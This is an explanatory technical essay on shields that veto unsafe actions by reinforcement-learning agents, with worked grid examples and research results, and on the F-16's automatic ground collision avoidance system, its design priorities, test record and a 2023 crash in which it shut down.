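Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the method with a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and has to learn which water levels waste the least energy. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and leaves at 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must never run dry or fill to 100 litres, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield takes four steps to build:

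1. Write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) forbids an overflow. The formula G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) makes a valve that has just opened stay open for two more seconds.
2. Build an abstract model of the environment. It keeps only what matters to the rule (here the water level, not the energy use) and lists everything that could happen next, without probabilities.
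3. Treat the model as a game. The agent picks actions, an opponent picks any outcome that the model allows, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. Solving the game gives the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can avoid losing for ever. This is the safe set again, for a world with separate states and steps.
4. Allow an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

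The tank's game has 602 states, and the resulting shield will not open the valve above 93 litres, a limit nobody wrote into the rule. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second adds 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank.

The method works for rules whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The drone never hits a building" is such a rule, but "the drone eventually arrives" isn't, because at any moment it might still be on its way.

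### A grid worked by hand

Suppose a robot and a cart share a warehouse with five free cells:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | (shelf) |

The robot and the cart take turns, with the robot going first. Each can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right, and they must never be in the same cell. The model lets the cart make any of these moves, so the shield has to allow for a cart that chases the robot.

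There are 20 ways to place the two in different cells. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard algorithm, which works backwards from the violations. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can bring about a violation or a state already marked. With the robot about to move, the passes go like this:

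- **First pass.** The robot is in C and the cart is in B. The robot can stay and let the cart drive into it, or drive into the cart. This state is dangerous.
- **Second pass.** The robot is in C and the cart is in A or E. If the robot stays, the cart can move to B, which is the state from the first pass. If the robot moves to B, the cart can hit it there. Both states are dangerous.
- **Third pass.** The robot is in C and the cart is in D. The robot can escape to B, which the cart can't reach in one move. From then on it can always go to the corner of the square A-B-E-D diagonally opposite the cart. This state is safe, and so are all the others, so the algorithm stops.

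The winning region therefore has 17 of the 20 states. If the robot is in B and the cart is in A, the shield allows only the move to E. It never allows the robot to enter C, even to fetch a parcel, because the cart's next move could make the position dangerous. This is true even when the cart is in D, as far away as it can be.

That makes sense only if the cart is an adversary. Suppose the engineers know that the cart repeats the loop A, B, E, D forever. If they add this route to the model, the shield lets the robot into C, because C is the only cell the cart never visits.

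### Offer a list or correct a choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shields easy to add to them. A post-shield works with almost any policy, including one that no longer learns.

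When a shield blocks an action, it has to supply a replacement. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the usual practice of picking a safe action at random or using a fixed fallback. Their shield simulates the safe options a few steps ahead and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. In grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

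Engineers also choose when to use the shield. If they turn it on only after training, the agent can crash repeatedly while learning, which is fine in a simulator but expensive with a real robot. Running the shield during training prevents those crashes but also changes what the agent learns.

Early experiments suggested that the change mostly helps. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation without affecting the score. In a grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path.

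Könighofer and colleagues report a similar result for a simulated delivery drone sharing its airspace with a second drone that might try to ram it. The shielded agent never broke the rule, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed because the shield handled the hard part, avoiding the other drone. The researchers also warn that shielding can slow learning, since an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states.

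*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the whole procedure for a family of grid worlds. An unshielded agent crossing slippery ground near lava reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, while shielded agents rarely fell in. The software generates the model from the environment's code, and the user never has to look at it. This is convenient in a simulator, but nobody can generate a model of a real warehouse this way.

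### When no action is perfectly safe

The safety game treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one, so in a windy or crowded world it may block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, add probabilities to the model. For each action they compute its risk, meaning the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve after taking it. The shield allows an action if

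δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action available)

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it may do anything. Because the test is relative, at least one action always passes, even when every option is bad.

Their main test was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. They estimated the ghosts' habits from observation and computed the risk over the next 10 steps. Leaving the dots out of the safety model cut it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². These are the averages over 300 training games:

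| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, the player's capture can become unavoidable more than 10 steps before it happens, so the shield acts too late. A monitor that doesn't look far enough ahead fails in the same way.

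The relative test also has a flaw, because it blocks even a slightly risky move when another move carries no risk. Suppose the warehouse cart now chooses among its possible moves at random, staying put included, and the robot enters C while the cart is in D. To hit the robot within three moves, the cart has to go to A or E (probability 2/3), then to B (1/3), then to C (1/4). The risk is 1/18, or about 6%. Staying in B would carry no risk, and 1/18 times any positive δ is more than zero, so the shield blocks the move into C however leniently the engineers set δ.

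Könighofer and colleagues use an absolute limit instead. An action is acceptable if its risk over a fixed number of steps is at most ε, so a limit of 10% would let the robot into C. They tested this with a drone that the wind sometimes pushed off course. With a limit of zero, the drone took a long detour round a building. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, learned faster, and earned more reward than with a zero limit or no shield. Violations fell as the limit got stricter.

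An absolute limit on the risk of each action still doesn't limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses four times between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk is supposed to stay within 10%. Each time, the shield can allow the risky action because the agent could choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action every time has a 34% chance of disaster.

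*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield, however carefully designed, can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every acceptable policy alone. The proof concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard probabilistic models in reinforcement learning. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot down one of two corridors, in each of which it can either drive carefully or crash, and the acceptable risk of a crash is 50%. A policy that crashes in only one corridor meets the limit, and one that crashes in both doesn't. When the robot is about to crash in the left corridor, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. If it blocks the crash, it interferes with the acceptable policy that crashes only in the left corridor. If it allows crashes in both corridors, the risk can reach 100%.

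Heck and colleagues' answer is a shield that starts out strict and adds permissions after each episode, but only if the total risk stays within the limit. They compared it with a classical shield, which allows no avoidable risk, and with a version of Jansen's shield that looks at the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. This table gives the results for agents that cared only about reward:

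| Shield | Power management: risk (limit 1%) | Actions allowed | Drone delivery: risk (limit 20%) | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | all | 24.0% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 77% | 0% | 21% |
| Difference in risk | 47.9% | all | 24.0% | all |
| Heck and colleagues | 1.0% | 79% | 16.0% | 54% |

In these two cases the difference-based shield did nothing. Anyone assessing a probabilistic shield should therefore ask whether its percentage applies to one action or to the whole mission.

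### If the model is wrong

All these guarantees apply only to the model. In the earlier example's model, the cart always drives in a circle. If the real cart one day turns into C while the robot is waiting there, the robot is in the one cell with no way out, and the shield put it there because C was safe under the model.

It is also worth checking what a shield does after the environment does something its model rules out. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work where the model holds, so the agent wins the game as soon as the environment departs from the model. After that, nothing requires the shield to block any action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region.

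Alshiekh and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that some model is unavoidable, because without one there is no way to tell which actions are unsafe. They add that the model can be crude, as long as it includes everything the environment might do. This is a good answer for a water tank, whose flow rates have physical limits. It is weaker for a car on a street, because a shield whose model included everything that might happen there would never let the car move.

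Probabilities are easier to get wrong, because someone has to estimate them. If a robot tries a move 100 times and never slips, the obvious estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, but a 95% confidence interval runs up to 3.6%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields that must meet the safety limit for every probability in such intervals. They compare these with shields built on the obvious estimates in three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state.

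The shields built on plain estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few or a moderate number of samples. Their agents still earned good rewards, so a team that looked only at reward would have picked the unsafe design. The robust shields met the requirement throughout, but they were overcautious with little data, and in one version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were too small to build a shield at all. The safety figures come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, which is enough to detect frequent failures but not a failure rate of one in a thousand.

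Their shield also avoids the coin-toss problem, because it requires the agent to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible outcomes before each step. In the two-corridor example, the agent would have to assign the whole budget to the left or the right, or split it, before the coin landed. The shield then needs no assumption about what the agent would have done in the other corridor.

Intervals only cover errors in the model's numbers, though. If an event never occurs in the samples, the user must specify either that it is impossible or how rare an event can be. If the model leaves out something that matters, such as a wet floor, more samples from the same simulator won't reveal it.

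Other researchers try to do without a full model. The shield in *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk, and its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) learn to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. They report considerably safer training than with step-by-step shields, at the same task performance. These methods can be used where nobody has a model, but they put a learned component inside the veto layer, which was supposed to protect against learned components.

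Recent tests on robot arms show a wide gap between theory and practice. The policies are large networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield cut the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, with no significant change in how often the robot completed its task. That is a large improvement, but a robot that hits something in about a quarter of its attempts is still not safe. *CarryOn* (2026) reports violations in 53% of episodes even for a policy trained on nearly 20,000 safe demonstrations. With the paper's shield, a different policy had violations in 17% of episodes, compared with 42% under a rival method. Both papers use the word "shield" for something closer to a safety filter that is not based on a safety game.

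### Too many states, or too little to see

Even a correct model may be too big to solve. Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states, after removing everything irrelevant to safety. Jansen and colleagues got further in Pac-Man by treating each ghost separately and ignoring those too far away to matter, but their largest maze still took about six hours. Another option is to compute an action's risk only when the action comes up, looking a limited number of steps ahead.

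The sizes get worse when the agent can't see the whole state, because the shield then has to consider every state that fits the observations. Suppose the warehouse robot is in D and can't tell whether the cart is in B or C. Any move is safe if the cart is in C, but the robot has to stay put if the cart is in B, so the shield only allows it to stay put. Now suppose the robot is in B and can't tell whether the cart is in A or E. If the cart is in A, the only safe move is to E, and if the cart is in E, the only safe move is to A. No action is safe in both cases, so the shield must keep the robot from getting into that situation.

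*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the safety requirements into parts and computes a shield for each. The method kept agents safe in environments 100 times larger than other model-based methods could handle. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) deals with a classifier that returns a set of possible states instead of a single guess. The shield needs an entry for every possible set, and 20 states give more than a million sets, so the paper suggests computing entries only for the sets that occur in operation.

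Shielding assumes that the true state is among those the shield checks. In the Seaquest experiment, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real machine has no such source, and if its camera misses a cart, the shield cannot correct the error.

### If the policy comes to depend on its shield

An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad action may never learn to avoid it, as happened to the pendulum networks that learned only from the fallback's replacements. Yet Könighofer and colleagues recommend a very similar approach for post-shields. They would credit the reward to the action that the shield carried out, because otherwise the agent links rewards to the wrong actions. This helps the agent learn its task, but it can also keep the agent from learning which actions are dangerous.

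*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found the same problem when the shield was switched off suddenly after training. Its remedy is to apply the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent begins to experience the penalties. This lets the agent break the rule during training, and the paper suggests it for cases where a violation is unfortunate rather than critical to safety.

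The simplest reply is to leave the shield on permanently. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a post-shield has to stay on after training, even if the agent is penalized for every correction, because nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* says that engineers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. Alshiekh and colleagues have the better argument for a machine that can kill someone, because a policy that maximizes reward can still be unsafe.

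*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and treats dependence on a safety filter as useful. Its robots train and operate with the same filter, and they learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. Such a policy makes better use of the actions the filter allows than one trained without it. However, the theory assumes a perfect filter and the experiments use a learned approximation, so the policy may also adapt to the filter's errors.

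Keeping the shield on answers the objection only as long as the shield's model is right, so how often the policy proposes dangerous actions still matters. Engineers can measure this by running the trained policy in a simulator with the shield recording its vetoes but not enforcing them, much as Phan and colleagues did. If the count is high, the shield is the machine's only protection, and engineers need stronger evidence that the shield's model is right.

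## Decide when to intervene: automatic ground collision avoidance

Most of the shields described above ran in simulators, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected US Air Force F-16s in everyday flying since the autumn of 2014. Its fallback is an autopilot that performs a single manoeuvre.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training flight on 5 May 2016. In Hobbs and colleagues' account, the student was turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity) over the Arizona desert and passed out. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed "two recover" three times,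 "two" being the student. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Fighter Sweep, a website for military aviation enthusiasts, gives its speed at the start of the recovery as 652 knots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the student woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

An unconscious pilot could not respond to the recorded voice or the instructor. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give two more reasons why warnings had not solved the problem. Pilots stop trusting a warning system that often gives false alarms, and a pilot who does react may misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

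Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is unaware of the danger or can't avoid it in time. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### From the terrain map to the pull-up

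Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out how the system works. Skoog managed the project at NASA. The computer repeats the first four steps throughout the flight:

1. **Sense the aircraft's own state.** The existing navigation equipment supplies position, speed and attitude (which way the nose and wings are pointing). The design needs no extra sensors.
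2. **Scan the terrain map.** The aircraft carries a digital map of ground heights. The software selects an area of the map around the aircraft's likely path, divides it into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This turns a landscape into a simple side-on profile. It is also cautious, because a peak near the edge of the area counts as if it were straight ahead.
3. **Predict the recovery path.** The prediction starts with a short delay on the present course. Then come a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The calculation allows for the aircraft's weight, its thrust, and whatever it is carrying under its wings.
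4. **Compare the two.** The software finds where the predicted path comes closest to the profile, and allows for errors in both. It also demands some clearance, which the pilot can choose before the flight.
5. **Fly the recovery.** If waiting any longer would use up the clearance, the autopilot takes control, flies the manoeuvre it has just predicted, and hands control back once the danger has passed.

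This is the implicit approach described earlier, applied to a single recovery path. It suits fighters, whose pilots often fly toward the ground on purpose, intending to pull up in time.

### When the system does nothing

Step 5 could kill a pilot if step 1 went wrong. If the navigation equipment reported that an upright aircraft was upside down, the autopilot would roll it on to its back, and the 5 g pull would then send it into the ground.

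Skoog's first design criterion is therefore that the system may manoeuvre only if there is reasonable certainty that this won't make things worse. Integrity checks test whether the data and equipment are fit to use, first when the software decides that a recovery is necessary and again before the autopilot acts. If a subsystem that the recovery needs has failed, Auto GCAS stays off.

It also stays off when a pull-up would be wrong or impossible. A pilot who is landing intends to touch down. During air-to-air refuelling the aircraft flies a few metres from a tanker, and a sudden 5 g pull could destroy both. At low speed the wings can't produce enough lift. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that needs 130 knots to hold itself up needs about 290 to pull 5 g. Skoog's flight tests covered speeds from 200 knots upwards, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight.

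Pilots can override a recovery or switch the system off. Their ability to switch it off shaped the design more than any other fact about them.

### Why preventing crashes comes third

The designers ranked their requirements, and both Skoog and Lyons and colleagues give the same order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

This makes sense even for a system whose purpose is to prevent collisions, because Auto GCAS runs on every flight and almost no flight needs it. A fault that endangered one ordinary flight in ten thousand could easily kill more pilots than the system saved.

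The second requirement outranks the third because pilots can turn the system off. A fighter pilot may be flying low to avoid enemy radar, or lining up an attack. An unnecessary fly-up (the pilots' word for an automatic recovery) would expose the aircraft to radar or spoil the attack. One such experience could be enough to make a pilot turn the system off for good, and it can't prevent a crash when it's off.

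Suppose one design prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they fly a quarter of their hours with it off. If collisions are equally likely in every hour, it prevents about 74% of them. A less sensitive design that prevents 90%, and that pilots never turn off, is better.

Many civil aircraft carry terrain awareness and warning systems, which sound an alarm but don't take control. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, write that operators often ignore or disable those prone to nuisance alerts. In 2015 a sightseeing aircraft flew into a mountain in Alaska in worsening weather, killing all nine people on board. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Says Don't Mute TAWS Alerts* lists it among several crashes in which the warning system was switched off or inhibited.

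LeClair and colleagues, whose team had helped to test Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, distinguish between the first two requirements. A nuisance activation comes from a system that is working as designed, and the pilot doesn't have to react quickly to prevent an accident. An activation that could lead to a crash unless the pilot stepped in is a hazard, and it falls under "do no harm". The same false veto can therefore be either, depending on where it happens. A needless pull-up is a nuisance at 10,000 feet in clear air but could be fatal underneath another aircraft.

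### How late pilots would leave it

To prevent a crash without getting in the pilot's way, the system has to act later than the pilot would, but before the last moment at which a recovery can succeed. Experiments are needed to find out whether there is any time between these two points.

Lyons and colleagues describe how the developers had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up by hand when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated how anxious they had felt, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. They wanted a recovery to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's available performance, and timely, starting neither too early nor too late.

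The nuisance budget is the time between the pilots' limit, before which a recovery would be a nuisance, and the last moment when a recovery can still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. The automatic recovery should start within this interval.

Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground. Skoog's briefing insists that time is the better measure, and some simple physics shows why. If an aircraft flies at a constant speed v in a dive of angle θ, with its wings already level, and pulls n times the force of gravity g, then

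height lost = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

At 500 knots, a 5 g pull gives these figures:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost by waiting 1.5 seconds first |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 80 ft | 220 ft |
| 30° | 730 ft | 630 ft |
| 60° | 2,600 ft | 1,100 ft |
| 90° | 4,900 ft | 1,270 ft |

A system that pulled up at a fixed height would have to do so at around 5,000 feet to survive a vertical dive, so it would interrupt every low-level flight. The time remaining depends on the speed, the dive angle and the aircraft's performance together. Lyons and colleagues report that a single equation could approximate the pilots' sense of timing, and that the same timing rule applies to all aircraft because the "aggressive" part already reflects what each one can do.

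This result is usually called the 1.5-second criterion, under which an automatic recovery is acceptable if the pilot had no more than about 1.5 seconds left to start one. In Skoog's briefing, however, 1.5 seconds is the shortest reaction time that test crews would deliberately fly to, not a measured limit of what pilots will tolerate. Lyons and colleagues describe the pilots' limit without reducing it to one number, and they say that pilots add a buffer when visibility is poor, the air is rough or the situation is changing fast. So 1.5 seconds is best treated as an approximate threshold.

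The system's combined errors must fit within those 1.5 seconds. A main aim of the flight tests was to measure how much error came from the navigation equipment, the terrain map and the autopilot. The table shows that such errors matter most in shallow dives. A 100-foot map error takes up less than a tenth of the 1.5 seconds in a 60-degree dive but almost half in a 10-degree dive. A low, fast, shallow approach to rising ground is therefore harder for the system to handle than a steep dive from 17,000 feet.

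The test crews simulated every run first and approached the limit in steps. They began with at least 4 seconds of reaction time, then reduced it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they were no longer comfortable. On a typical run, the pilot aimed the aircraft at a peak while a control room counted down. If the controllers called an abort, the pilot pressed a button that started the same recovery manually.

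### What the test pilots trusted

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they did or didn't trust Auto GCAS. The main reason for trust was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots didn't want an automatic system interfering with their work, and became much more accepting of Auto GCAS once they had seen that it wouldn't.

It also helped that the pilots had watched the system work repeatedly in tests. They had notice of a recovery too, because two arrowheads on the head-up display (the glass screen in front of the pilot) move towards each other as it approaches and meet when it is about to begin. The manoeuvre was also familiar, since pilots already learn to do a wings-level 5 g pull in that situation.

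The study also raises the opposite danger, that a pilot who thinks Auto GCAS will always step in may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The arrowheads could make this worse by showing exactly how much room is left. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots start to rely on the system, the estimate of how many crashes it prevents no longer holds.

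These interviews are good evidence of what makes expert users accept a veto layer, but weaker evidence of how squadron pilots behave. Test pilots understand the system unusually well, the sample of 15 is small, and Skoog co-wrote the study. The study also didn't measure how often pilots turn the system off. Fighter Sweep's writer had yet to meet an F-16 pilot who disliked the system, which fits the interviews but is anecdotal.

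### The record

Auto GCAS took a long time to reach service. Skoog reports that by 2009 a research F-16 had flown tests of ground and air collision avoidance for 22 years, making more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995 the system saved the research aircraft. Skoog counts seven preventable crashes and five deaths since the project to put the technology into production began.

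Air Combat Command reports that a later campaign, which ended in the autumn of 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent and resembled real emergencies, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560 (at 95% confidence). That is excellent for an emergency system, though far from one in a billion. The system doesn't need to come close to that rate, because it acts only when the pilot would otherwise probably die.

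The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Lyons and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the designers intended the system to prevent "up to 98% of historical incidents". The 98% is therefore a design figure based on past accidents, not a count of crashes after 2014.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, all F-16s, which is the highest published count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page gives an earlier total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The system first went into the newer F-16s with digital flight controls (Blocks 40 and 50), and more than 600 of these now carry it. Lockheed Martin expected the older Block 30 aircraft to follow in 2020. The F-35 has its own version, which finished flight testing in 2018 and began entering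 the fleet in 2019. The F-35 program office estimates that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's lifetime. The F-22 uses a different system, which these figures don't cover.

Counting a rescue requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. There is little doubt in the Arizona case, because the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but a pilot who was only distracted might have looked up in time. Even so, a dozen cases over several years are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, and few veto layers have such evidence. The published totals don't include nuisance fly-ups in squadron service, although the designers ranked avoiding these above preventing crashes.

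Crashes of aircraft without the system provide a rough comparison. Marine Corps Times' *Could a fighter jet software upgrade have saved this pilot's life* (2024) examines the death of a Navy pilot, Lieutenant Bullock, in a jet that didn't have Auto GCAS. Billie Flynn, a former Lockheed Martin test pilot who has flown three versions of the system, read the investigation and said that Auto GCAS "would have saved Lt. Bullock, period". Air Force Reserve Command quotes the commander of the F-16 test squadron on a similar crash in 2001, which killed one of the squadron's pilots and a photographer. Both people had worked on the system, so they may be biased in its favor, but they also know better than most what it can do.

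### A crash in an aircraft that had it

On 6 May 2023 an F-16C that did have Auto GCAS took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea and crashed in a field less than three minutes later. The pilot ejected 710 feet above the ground and suffered minor injuries. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* explains why the system didn't act.

About 11 seconds after take-off, as the aircraft was entering cloud, it lost part of its electrical power. This disrupted the unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation, which supplies the aircraft's position and orientation. Auto GCAS reported a failure and shut down. The manual version of the recovery, which a disoriented pilot can start with a button, also stopped working.

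The pilot's main horizon display kept moving but was wrong, with no warning of the fault. The pilot used it to recover from a climb that was too steep. For a few seconds the pilot could see the ground through a gap in the clouds and levelled the wings by eye. Once the aircraft was back in cloud, the main display showed the nose high and the standby instrument showed it low. When the aircraft came out of the cloud, it was too low and too steep to save.

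Auto GCAS did the right thing by its own ranking, because without reliable attitude data an attempted recovery might have flown the aircraft into the ground. But this left a disoriented pilot in cloud, the person the system was built for, without protection. The pilot's displays and the veto layer depended on the same navigation unit, so one electrical fault disrupted the displays and disabled the veto layer.

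This crash wouldn't count against the 98% figure, because Lyons and colleagues define controlled flight into terrain as involving a properly working aircraft. That definition is reasonable for classifying accidents, but it leaves out cases where the same problem defeats both the pilot and the protection, which are important to someone deciding how far to rely on the system.

Nine days earlier, the same aircraft had reported an Auto GCAS failure, which may have been a warning sign. Mechanics replaced the navigation unit's batteries, and the new ones passed their checks, but the same fault appeared again on the last flight. The investigators found no evidence that the earlier fault was relevant. They couldn't determine what caused the power loss because the crash had destroyed too much of the aircraft.

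Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes a later loss of the same kind. In December 2023, another F-16C from the same wing crashed in bad weather after its navigation unit failed. Any Auto GCAS on board would have lost the same data the pilot did.

### The same idea in a Cessna

Small private aircraft seem to need this protection even more than fighters do. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that automatic ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in US general aviation (roughly, private and instructional flying) and save about 110 lives a year. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for the study, which examines a version that NASA developed and adapted to small aircraft.

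The light aircraft in the study, a Cessna 172, can't pull 5 g and climb away like an F-16, but it flies slowly enough to turn away from a hill. The software therefore predicts three escapes instead of one: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb, and a climbing turn to the right. As the aircraft approaches the ground, the software rules out the escapes one after another. To give the pilot as much time as possible, it waits until the last escape is about to become impossible before flying it.

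Hook and colleagues tested the system's protection in more than 60,000 simulated flights with random starting conditions. It prevented a crash in 98.45% of the cases where it was needed. Many of the failures happened in very mountainous country, close to the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift. Left turns were the least effective escape, protecting the aircraft in 96.6% of cases, compared with 98.8% for right turns. In a separate test, the software's predictions were also least accurate for left turns.

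To test how often the software would intervene unnecessarily, the team replayed real flights through it. Many aircraft broadcast their position and speed about once a second. The team took recordings of these broadcasts from Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles from January to April 2021, and calculated missing details such as bank angle. The recordings covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 flying hours. The software would have taken control at least once in 34% of the segments, and 6,757 times in total, or twice per flying hour, even though all the aircraft had been flying normally or practising.

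Most of the activations were near runways. The software already defined rectangles around known runways in which it would not act, and in the March data these raised the share of segments without an activation from 40% to 66%. But an aircraft on final approach is low before it reaches the rectangle, and student pilots practise landings repeatedly, so one flight could trigger the same false recovery many times. Hook and colleagues warn that an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft. Under LeClair and colleagues' definition, some of these activations would be hazards, not just nuisances.

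The 34% is probably somewhat too high. A few activations came from faulty recordings, such as an aircraft that appeared to drop to sea level within seconds. Others were justified, such as when a student practised emergency landings away from any runway. The calculations also left out the wind. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap between the number of activations and the number of preventable fatal accidents. LeClair and colleagues give a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours in general aviation. If the system could prevent 26% of them, it would prevent one about every 390,000 hours. At two activations an hour, that is nearly 800,000 unnecessary recoveries for each fatal accident prevented. The ratio is rough, because it compares training-heavy flying at one airport with a national accident rate. But even if engineers removed 99% of the false activations,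 thousands would remain for each fatal accident prevented.

LeClair and colleagues found low nuisance when they flew another version of the NASA software on a real aircraft, including at low level and around airports. Their test covered 53 flights and 61 hours, and also uncovered critical deficiencies in the software. Hook and colleagues' replay is the better guide to everyday use, because it covers over 50 times as many hours and the pilots did not know their flying would be used to test a safety system. But the flight test shows that the nuisance problem may come from tuning rather than a basic flaw in the idea.

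The Cessna version isn't ready under the designers' ranking, because it fails the second requirement and perhaps the first, although it matches the fighter version's 98% for protection.

### Why fighters were a good place to start

The Cessna results highlight two advantages the F-16's designers had. Mountains don't move, so engineers could map the danger in advance and measure the map's errors, whereas the shields described earlier had to allow for carts, ghosts and rival drones that might go anywhere. The F-16's motion is also well understood. The monitor needs to predict only a few seconds of flight under an autopilot whose commands are known in advance, and the developers could check those predictions against thousands of real recoveries.

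They also needed only one manoeuvre. When a fast jet is about to hit the ground, rolling upright and pulling hard is nearly always right, and it is what the pilot would have done. The Cessna's three escape manoeuvres add flexibility, and LeClair and colleagues think they may allow gentler recoveries with few nuisance activations. But each manoeuvre needs its own accurate prediction, as the weaker left turn shows.

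Another advantage is that the monitor doesn't have to account for the pilot's intentions, because nobody flying at 500 knots and seconds from impact means to carry on. A Cessna descending near an airport is usually about to land, and its position and speed may look much the same if the pilot is making a fatal mistake. Fighter pilots lower their landing gear before landing, which gives designers a simple signal, but the wheels of a typical Cessna 172 are always down.

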